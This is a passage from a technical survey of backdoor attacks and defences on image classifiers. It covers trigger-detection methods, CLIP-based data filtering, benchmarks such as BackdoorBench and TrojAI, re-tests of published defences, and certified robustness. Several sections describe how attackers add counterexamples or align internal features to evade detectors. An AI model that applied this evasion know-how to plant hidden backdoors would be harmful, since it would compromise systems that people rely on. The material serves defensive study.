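The first two terms are the margin. C_t is the average cosine similarity between the features of the input x and the masked features of the clean images, with negative values counted as 0. The constant λ, set to 400 in the paper, controls how strongly the search avoids the ordinary features.

The assumption is that a triggered image gets the target label without having the target class's usual features. Measurements on CIFAR-10 support this for patches. In the last convolutional layer, clean target-class images had an average similarity of 0.56 to one another's masked features, whereas images with the 3×3 patch had a similarity of only 0.32 to those features. For the one-pixel trigger, the figures were 0.71 and 0.27.

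### Tests with a patch and a single pixel

Yang and colleagues tested both detectors on the ResNet-18 networks described earlier, ten clean and ten attacked for each kind of trigger. They ran each detector on each network five times from different random starting points, giving 50 trials for each set of ten networks. A detection counted only if the detector identified the right target class. Figures are percentages of trials. The last two rows are attacks with counterexamples, which are triggered images from other classes with their correct labels.

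| Networks | MM-BD correct | MM-BD with orthogonalization correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86 | 96 |
| 3×3 patch, all source classes | 82 | 92 |
| One pixel, all source classes | 100 | 100 |
| 3×3 patch, one source class | 66 | 96 |
| One pixel, one source class | 68 | 100 |
| 3×3 patch, one source class, counterexamples | 40 | 70 |
| One pixel, one source class, counterexamples | 20 | 94 |

The false-alarm rate fell from 14% to 4%, or from seven of 50 trials to two. The drop is encouraging, but the estimate is imprecise because the trials involve only ten clean networks, and both remaining false alarms could come from the same one. The rate also depends on the settings. It was 16% with λ at 100, and 30% with one clean image per class instead of ten.

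The improvement on backdoored networks is easier to trust where it is large, as it is for the attack in the last row. Maximising the raw logit instead of the margin, with the same penalty, detected that attack in only 46% of trials.

Detection was easier at higher poisoning rates in these tests. When Yang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate of the label-consistent attack from 5% to 10%, MM-BD's detection rate rose from 30% to 78%, and the rate with orthogonalization rose from 76% to 100%. The results also varied with the network. Orthogonalization detected the patch in 92% of trials with VGG-16 and 78% with a vision transformer, but these figures dropped to 36% and 20% when the attack included counterexamples.

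The counterexamples are meant to reduce collateral damage to other classes. For the patch, detection became harder as that damage fell. Without counterexamples, collateral damage was 54.27% and the improved detector was right 96% of the time. With the most counterexamples tested, collateral damage was 11.77% and the detector was right 46% of the time, while attack success fell only from 92.16% to 88.85%.

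The reason is probably the same one that makes STRIP miss triggers limited to some classes. Once the network has learned to respond to the patch only on ships, the patch alone no longer produces a large margin, so a search for the trigger alone will find less.

### Separating training data with CLIP

A defender who has the training data can also compare the suspicious network with an independent one. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a public model trained to match images with captions. CLIP classifies 89.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without further training, by comparing each image with the names of the ten classes.

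Each training image gets two scores, one from CLIP and one from the suspicious network after five epochs of training. Both use the same formula, where y is the label that came with the image:

S = −log p_y(x)

Despite the paper's title, the score is the cross-entropy loss of the given label, not the entropy that STRIP uses. Suppose an image of a ship with a white square is labeled "airplane". If CLIP gives airplane a probability of 1%, the CLIP score is 4.6. If the suspicious network gives it 99.9%, that network's score is 0.001. The image stands out because its CLIP score is high and its score from the suspicious network is low.

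Xu and colleagues rank all images by CLIP's score and by the suspicious network's score, and flag any image in the highest 10% of the first ranking or the lowest 10% of the second. They treat an image as clean if it is in neither the highest 20% of the first nor the lowest 20% of the second, and leave the remaining images out of both groups. The CLIP score detects wrong labels, but the labels in a clean-label attack are right, so there the defence relies on the suspicious network's low loss, the signal used in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*.

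The network then continues training on the clean group as usual, while at the same time being trained to give the flagged images' labels a lower probability and to match CLIP's outputs on those images. With the BadNets patch at a 5% poisoning rate, the attack's success rate fell from 93.8% to 0.0%, and clean accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.8%. At 1% poisoning, success fell from 73.8% to 2.7% and clean accuracy from 93.2% to 92.6%.

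The two lists of 10% contain 5,000 images each, so depending on how much they overlap, the defence flags between 5,000 and 10,000 images even if none are poisoned. At a 5% poisoning rate, at least half of the flagged images must be clean. If the defence catches all 2,500 poisoned images, it also flags between 5% and 16% of the clean ones. CLIP misclassifies roughly one in ten CIFAR-10 images, and many of those will be high on its list.

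Clean accuracy holds up despite this, probably because the network still learns from the flagged images using CLIP's labels, which are usually correct for clean images. The method is therefore better for repairing a network than for detecting whether it was attacked.

The defence also depends on how well CLIP classifies the images. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, CLIP was only 13.4% accurate, and one attack still succeeded on 100% of images after the defence. With a version of CLIP that was 38.8% accurate, the attack's success rate fell to 2.6%. On CIFAR-10, planting a BadNets backdoor in CLIP did not defeat the defence, even when the backdoor had the same trigger and target as the attack on the network. In that case, the suspicious network's low loss on the poisoned images probably made them detectable.

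### Confidence on clean images and attacks that hide the signal

The main objection to all these methods is that high confidence is common on clean images. Ullah and Khojasteh's CIFAR-10 network gave more than half of the test images a top probability above 0.99999, so a rule that flagged confident predictions would flag most of the dataset.

Defenders reply that STRIP, SCALE-UP and PSBD measure how much a prediction changes under disturbance, and MM-BD compares classes within one network, so none of them relies on plain confidence. STRIP and PSBD also set their thresholds using clean images, so the defender can choose roughly how many false alarms to accept. This partly answers the objection, but some clean predictions also stay firm under disturbance, and a stricter threshold reduces false alarms only by letting more triggered images through.

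An attacker can also try to make the trigger produce less confident predictions. Some attacks do this by adding correctly labelled images with the trigger to the training data, as in Yang and colleagues' counterexamples. These attacks include WaNet, the warping attack, and Adaptive-Blend, a blended attack designed to escape detection. In *PSBD*'s CIFAR-10 tests, STRIP found 5.0% of the poisoned images from WaNet and 1.4% of those from Adaptive-Blend. PSBD found 100% and 98.2%, with false-positive rates of 11.6% and 18.4%.

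Other attacks train the network so that clean and triggered images have similar internal features. MM-BD detected nothing against one of these attacks, and adding orthogonalization raised the detection rate only to 40%. Orthogonalization did much better against a trigger that Yang and colleagues built from the target class's own features, although that trigger should have been hard to separate from those features. The detector was right in at least 90% of trials at every strength they tried.

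Researchers generally report that their defences survive attacks designed to defeat them. Gao and colleagues say that STRIP withstood an attempt to give clean and triggered images similar entropy, and Xu and colleagues kept attack success at or below 2.4% against two kinds of adapted attack. But both groups chose the attacks they tested, and they may have missed stronger ones.

The adaptive test in *PSBD* is also limited because it gives the attacker control of training, while PSBD is meant for a defender who trains the network himself and faces an attacker who can only supply data. In the test, the attacker trained the network so that clean images would also keep their predictions under dropout. PSBD then used a higher dropout rate, 0.8 instead of 0.7, and detected between 96.7% and 99.7% of the images with the patch, with false-positive rates of 13% to 16%.

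## How backdoor attacks and defences are benchmarked

When papers use different networks, triggers and settings, the same method can look good in one paper and poor in another, as STRIP did for its false-positive rate. A benchmark runs many attacks and defences under the same conditions, so readers can compare the results.

### What a benchmark fixes and reports

A backdoor benchmark fixes the dataset, the network and its training settings, the trigger, the poisoning rate and what the defender can access. The defender may have the suspicious training set, the trained network or both, and many defences also need clean images. In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues compared their defence with ten published ones. Five of the ten needed clean images, from 0.2% to 10% of the training set, which is 100 to 5,000 images on CIFAR-10.

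Papers define the poisoning rate differently. Most divide the number of altered images by the size of the whole training set, so a 10% rate on CIFAR-10 means 5,000 altered images. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) divide by the number of clean images instead, so a 10% rate means about 4,545 altered images if the total stays at 50,000.

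Benchmarks mainly measure clean accuracy and attack success rate before and after the defence. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues add robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class. A defence does little good if the network stops labelling a triggered ship "airplane" but labels it "truck" instead.

Wu and colleagues also use a single rating for each defence, the defence effectiveness rating:

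DER = (max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1) / 2

ΔASR is the fall in attack success and ΔACC is the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores close to 1. Suppose a backdoored network has 90% clean accuracy and 100% attack success. A defence that lowers these to 88% and 5% scores (0.95 − 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.965.

The rating gives a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of attack success, which can produce strange results. Replacing the network with one that labels every image "frog" would reduce attack success to 0% and clean accuracy to 10%. The rating would be 0.6, better than leaving the network alone. The problem would show up in robust accuracy, because only the frogs, 11% of the triggered images, would be labelled correctly.

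### How defences remove a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean images weakens the network's response to the trigger. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network, then trains the original to imitate that copy.

Pruning deletes the units that seem to cause the backdoor behaviour. Fine-pruning, one of the earliest methods, removes units that are barely active on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest. ANP, described earlier, is also a pruning method.

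Trigger reconstruction searches for the pattern itself. For each class y, Neural Cleanse looks for a mask m and a pattern t that minimise:

−log p_y((1 − m)·x + m·t) + λ·Σm

The first term, averaged over clean images x, rewards a pattern that sends them to class y. The second penalises large masks, with strength λ. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, the defender treats that class as the target and can then train the network on correctly labelled images that contain the reconstructed pattern. Stopping one pattern doesn't guarantee that similar ones stop working, as the alternative triggers described earlier show.

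### Which test images to count

As the first section showed, an inert patch gets an attack success rate of about 10% if a paper counts the 1,000 test images that already belong to the target class. With those images included, the rate R is:

R = 0.9·s + 0.1·a

Here s is the success rate on the other 9,000 images, and a is the share of triggered target-class images that the network still assigns to the target class. The table uses invented values, in percent.

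| Patch | s | a | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | 0.7 | 94 | 10.0 |
| Backdoor after a good defence | 3.0 | 94 | 12.1 |
| Working backdoor | 99.0 | 100 | 99.1 |

Papers measure attack success rate either on all triggered test images or only on those from outside the target class. The two measures agree closely for a strong attack and differ most for a weak one, so the choice matters more for defences than for attacks. If a defence reduces the rate outside the target class to 3%, a paper that counts all images would report 12.1%, which looks worse than the 8% reported for another defence in a paper that excludes the target class. A reader can convert the all-images rate R to the rate s outside the target class with s = (R − 0.1·a)/0.9, where a is the fraction of triggered target-class images that the model assigns to the target class.

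Papers don't always state whether they exclude target-class images when calculating the attack success rate. In their November 2025 review *The Last Line of Defense*, Abad and colleagues define the rate as backdoor activations divided by triggered inputs, which could mean either. Wu and colleagues state that attack success and robust accuracy can't add up to more than 100%. This is true only if they exclude the target class. Otherwise, if the target class is "airplane", a triggered airplane labelled "airplane" counts towards both, and a patch with no effect would have 10% attack success and 94% robust accuracy.

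The problem shrinks as the number of classes grows. On CIFAR-100, the target class makes up only 1% of the test images. When Abad and colleagues ran their defences on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 networks, the average attack success rate was between 0.0% and 0.8% for every defence.

### Testing without the patch

Excluding the target class isn't enough if the network gives other images the target label even without the trigger. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, found an extreme case in a network that identifies vehicles from spectrograms (pictures of sound) of street recordings. The attack added a 12×12-pixel white square to the spectrograms of 48 trucks, 0.5% of the dataset, and relabelled them as cars. The trained network labelled 94.87% of test trucks as cars, whether or not the square was present.

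The training set had only about 182 trucks, so the attack had mislabelled about 26% of them. Dahme concludes that the network could no longer learn what a truck sounds like and that the square added nothing. Relabelling the same number of trucks without adding a square had nearly the same effect, with 95.7% classified as cars. The test was small, since 94.87% matches 37 out of 39 recordings, but a working trigger would still have produced a visible difference.

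The damage from the false labels is less clear. Trucks make up 2.7% of the recordings, so a network that had recognised them before should have lost about 2.6 points of accuracy, but accuracy fell only from 87.6% to 87.44%. The clean network may already have been poor at recognising trucks, although Dahme reports that it almost never labelled them as cars.

CIFAR-10 has balanced classes, so a collapse like this is much less likely when the attacker poisons images from all classes. The risk is greater when the poisoned images all come from one class. If they are all ships, a poisoning rate of 0.5% affects 5% of the ships, and a rate of 2.6% would match the proportion in Dahme's experiment. At 10%, if the altered images replace the originals, the training set contains no correctly labelled ships.

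Researchers can correct for this by running the same test images through the backdoored network with and without the trigger and reporting how many get the target label each time, alongside the clean-network control described earlier.

### BackdoorBench

The 2024 version of BackdoorBench includes code for 16 attacks and 27 defences. Seven defences only detect poisoned images, and the other 20 aim to produce a safe network. Wu and colleagues chose classic methods and recent ones from leading venues, but left out any that had too many settings or gave different results from run to run. This makes the benchmark easier to reproduce but may exclude effective methods that are hard to run.

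The main experiments tested 12 attacks against 16 defences with five poisoning rates, four networks and four datasets. The reported evaluations cover 11,492 of the 15,360 combinations, about three quarters. Some combinations are impossible. For example, a clean-label attack can't poison 10% of CIFAR-100 because the target class makes up only 1% of it, and defences such as ANP rely on batch-normalisation layers, which not every network has.

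BadNets was easy to stop. Most of the defences Wu and colleagues tested had high ratings against it, on CIFAR-10 as on the other datasets. The defences generally stopped attacks without losing much accuracy on clean images. ANP did particularly well on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs, but much worse on Tiny ImageNet. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two early methods that look for poisoned images in the network's internal features, were ineffective on every dataset.

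The blended attack was much harder to remove and kept ratings low across all four datasets, so a defence tested only against BadNets may look better than it is.

In most CIFAR-10 tests, attack success and robust accuracy added up to nearly 100%, so when a defence stopped the trigger, the network usually recovered the correct label. The same was true for traffic signs, but not for CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes, but accuracy on ordinary images probably explains more. The traffic-sign dataset has 43 classes, yet a clean PreAct-ResNet18 classifies 98.11% of its images correctly, compared with 70.97% for CIFAR-100 and 57.81% for Tiny ImageNet. A network that often mislabels ordinary images will also mislabel many triggered ones after the backdoor is gone.

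Wu and colleagues also varied the main setting of each defence on CIFAR-10, using BadNets and the blended attack at a 5% poisoning rate. Results changed little across the range for Anti-Backdoor Learning and I-BAU, which trains the network to resist reconstructed triggers. Pruning methods were very sensitive to how much they removed. NAD lost a lot of clean accuracy when the imitation step had too much weight, but without that step it couldn't remove the blended attack. Testing each method at one published setting may therefore give little information about how it performs on another attack.

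### TrojanZoo, TrojAI and the Trojan Detection Challenge

TrojanZoo, which Pang and colleagues published in 2022, is the most similar benchmark to BackdoorBench. It also measures whether attacks still work against defences, and Wu and colleagues count eight attacks and 14 defences in it. Its analyses cover trigger size and transparency, whether a backdoor remains after someone adapts the network to another task, and how much a defence reduces accuracy.

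TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tests whether a detector can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one. The detector receives a trained network and returns a probability that it contains a backdoor. One of the scores, cross-entropy loss, heavily penalises confident mistakes. Giving a clean network a 99% probability of being backdoored results in a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.9 for a probability of 60%.

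A detector's score on such a collection doesn't show how many of its alarms would be correct in practice. Suppose it detects 95% of backdoored networks and falsely flags 5% of clean ones. If half the networks have backdoors, 95% of its alarms are correct, but if one network in 100 has a backdoor, only about 16% are.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS 2022 conference, had a track for detecting backdoored networks and another for building ones that were hard to detect. In a third track, entrants received networks known to be backdoored and had to name the target class and reconstruct the trigger.

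Scoring a reconstructed trigger is difficult. One common measure divides the area shared by the true and reconstructed masks by the total area they cover. If the true trigger is a 3×3 square and the reconstruction is a 5×5 square that contains it, the score is 9/25, or 36%. A pattern in another corner scores zero even if it makes the network predict the target class every time. Sun and colleagues found patterns that worked better than the planted trigger, so a search with a low overlap score may still have found a weakness.

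A high overlap doesn't remove the backdoor either. Defenders need a detector to decide whether to accept a network. If they have to keep using the network, they need to know whether the attack still works after a repair.

### Re-testing published defences

Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 backdoor removal methods in 288 attack scenarios, covering every combination of eight attacks, three datasets, four networks and three poisoning rates. The defender had the network and a small set of clean images, but no triggered images. The researchers tested three sizes of clean set and ran 122,236 experiments, an average of about nine for each combination of scenario, method and set size.

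Many defences gave some protection, but the results varied considerably between settings. Most newer defences were not substantially better or more consistent overall than two early ones. Papers that propose a defence usually report that it beats earlier ones, so many of those gains probably depend on the settings the researchers chose.

The 2025 review by Abad and colleagues helps explain why. They examined 183 papers on defences, published between 2018 and 2025, and found large gaps in how researchers test them:

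- More than 73% used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while about 20% used ImageNet.
- About 58% tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it.
- Fewer than half reported clean accuracy.
- About 5% reported running time.

They ran 15 defences in their own experiments, using the default settings in the published code because the original papers rarely explain how to choose settings for an unknown attack. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so they didn't directly check any published CIFAR-10 figure. The table gives percentages for some of the defences on CIFAR-100, averaged over several attacks and networks.

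| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poisoning | Clean accuracy, 1% poisoning | Attack success, 1% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 71.6 | 64.8 | 36.7 |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1 | 57.9 | 63.5 |
| NAD | 68.3 | 64.5 | 33.2 |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3 | 55.2 | 18.1 |
| I-BAU | 39.6 | 40.2 | 24.6 |
| Metasift | 12.6 | 12.3 | 22.7 |
| AIBD | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

AIBD has by far the lowest attack success rate, but only because it ruined the classifier. The averages also hide large differences between attacks. PDB and NAD reduced the success rate of simple, localised triggers to 1% or less, so most of their average success rates come from other kinds of attack.

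Metasift did badly on CIFAR-100, but it was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, where it kept clean accuracy at about 71% and attack success below 1%. Its default settings may suit ImageNet but not CIFAR-100. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably make several defences look worse than they could be. But a defender who tunes these settings needs a way to measure success, and usually has no triggered images to test on.

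They also propose a measure of how much the attack success rate against a defence varies between datasets. If the rates on three datasets are 10%, 20% and 60%, the mean is 30% and the average distance from it is 20 points. The rate varied least for Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB. But the first two reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet to nearly zero, and PDB failed there completely, so this measure should be read alongside clean accuracy.

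Chance also has a large effect on benchmark results. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with the BadNets patch and a 0.5% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely between runs for more than half of them. A ranking based on one run of each defence could easily change if the runs were repeated.

Repeating every test takes a lot of computing time. The 2,798 completed experiments took more than 170 days in total, about an hour and a half each. PDB, AIBD and Compatibility Clustering did not always finish within ten hours, and some ImageNet runs failed after using more than 300 GB of memory. Several defences took longer on clean networks than on backdoored ones, so measuring only on backdoored networks can understate their running time.

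### Eleven defences on CIFAR-10 in 2026

The August 2026 comparison by Zhu and colleagues gives more recent figures for CIFAR-10. It covers eleven defences, including their own, Trapping and Removing, and uses the small WRN-16-1 network with a 10% poisoning rate.

Trapping and Removing relies on a trigger being easier to learn than an object. Before training, the defender adds a short second path, two layers deep in this network, from the input to the final classifier. The short path learns the trigger quickly, while extra terms in the loss push the main network to give different answers from it. After training, the defender deletes the short path, which also removes the backdoor if the method has worked.

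The table gives results, in percent, for clean training data and for the BadNets attack. The last column shows the rating calculated from the BadNets figures with BackdoorBench's formula.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, BadNets | Attack success, BadNets | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.19 | 90.46 | 99.93 | 0.500 |
| Fine-pruning | 86.44 | 87.21 | 5.63 | 0.955 |
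| NAD | 87.34 | 86.57 | 1.93 | 0.971 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 70.35 | 86.11 | 3.04 | 0.963 |
| DBD | 70.10 | 86.94 | 1.76 | 0.973 |
| CBD | 84.51 | 87.46 | 1.06 | 0.979 |
| ASD | 85.96 | 84.58 | 1.51 | 0.963 |
| V&B | 84.37 | 88.28 | 1.84 | 0.980 |
| PIPD | 85.92 | 89.13 | 0.64 | 0.990 |
| PDB | 82.60 | 81.60 | 0.21 | 0.954 |
| ESTI | 82.22 | 88.92 | 0.00 | 0.992 |
| Trapping and Removing | 90.37 | 89.85 | 0.00 | 0.997 |

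All eleven defences stopped most of the BadNets attack, which agrees with BackdoorBench's results. Their ratings differ little. For example, fine-pruning and PDB get almost the same rating, although the attack succeeded 27 times as often after fine-pruning as after PDB, and PDB reduced clean accuracy by nearly three times as much as fine-pruning did.

The differences are much larger in the column for clean data. Anti-Backdoor Learning and DBD each lost about 21 points of accuracy when there was no attack. Zhu and colleagues explain that defences that divide the training set into clean and poisoned images always treat some as poisoned, even if none are. A defender who uses one without knowing whether the data is poisoned therefore risks losing accuracy, and a benchmark that tests only poisoned datasets would not measure that loss.

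A defence's results against BadNets don't predict its results against other triggers. ESTI reduced the success rate of BadNets to 0.00%, but the blended attack still succeeded 64.54% of the time. With fine-pruning, the success rate was 5.63% for BadNets and averaged 20.81% over all ten attacks in the comparison.

Trapping and Removing defended best against BadNets and kept the most accuracy on clean data. The result is promising, but researchers usually know how to get the best out of their own method, and Zhu and colleagues chose the weight of one loss term separately for CIFAR-10 and for traffic signs. The defence also needs all its parts. When Zhu and colleagues removed one of its four extra loss terms, BadNets succeeded 99.69% of the time. Independent tests with other networks and lower poisoning rates would show whether the advantage holds.

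### What a certificate adds

An attack success rate, even one of 0.00%, covers only the attacks that someone ran, whereas a certificate covers every attack within stated limits. The certified defences described earlier dealt with patches added to test images. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) also covers changes to the training data. It assumes limits on how many training images the attacker can alter and on how much the attacker can change each of those images, its label and the test image.

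The defence trains many networks, each on a random sample of the training images, and returns the class that gets the most votes. Suppose the attacker has altered m of the n training images, and each network trains on k random draws. The probability that a network has seen no altered image is:

(1 − m/n)^k

With 50 altered images out of 50,000 and 100 random draws per network, an average of 90.5% of the networks see no altered image. The attack can therefore change at most 9.5% of the votes on average. If 70% of the networks would label an image "ship" after clean training and 20% "airplane", the worst possible result is 60.5% to 29.5%, and the answer is still "ship". The trigger can have any size or colour, because the calculation assumes that every network that saw an altered image votes as the attacker wants.

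With 1,000 draws per network, the probability of avoiding every altered image falls to 36.8% and the guarantee no longer holds. But a network trained on only 100 images won't be very accurate, so certified accuracy is often far below ordinary accuracy.

Rose and Oprea also add random noise to the images. If the attacker can make only small changes, the noise hides much of their effect, so even networks trained on altered images may vote correctly. This allows stronger guarantees than sampling alone, but the advantage shrinks quickly as the permitted changes grow. On handwritten digits, it had almost vanished when the limit on the square root of the sum of the squared changes rose from 1 to 2.

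For CIFAR-10 they trained 1,000 networks and set this limit at 0.5 for both training and test images. The white square far exceeds it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning nine grey-blue water pixels white changes the image by about 3.5, and turning just one white changes it by about 1.2. For the backdoor experiments, they also assumed that every training image kept its correct label. Their certificates therefore apply to faint clean-label triggers but not to the BadNets square.

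Guarantees are hard to obtain on CIFAR-10 even within these limits. In one of Rose and Oprea's comparisons, RAB, an earlier method that adds noise but trains every network on the whole dataset, certified 18.4% of test images at the lowest poisoning level and none at the highest. Sampling helped considerably on the easier task of telling handwritten ones from sevens, where Rose and Oprea's method still certified more than 45% of test images with 2% of the training set poisoned, whereas RAB gave no useful guarantee once more than 0.5% was poisoned.
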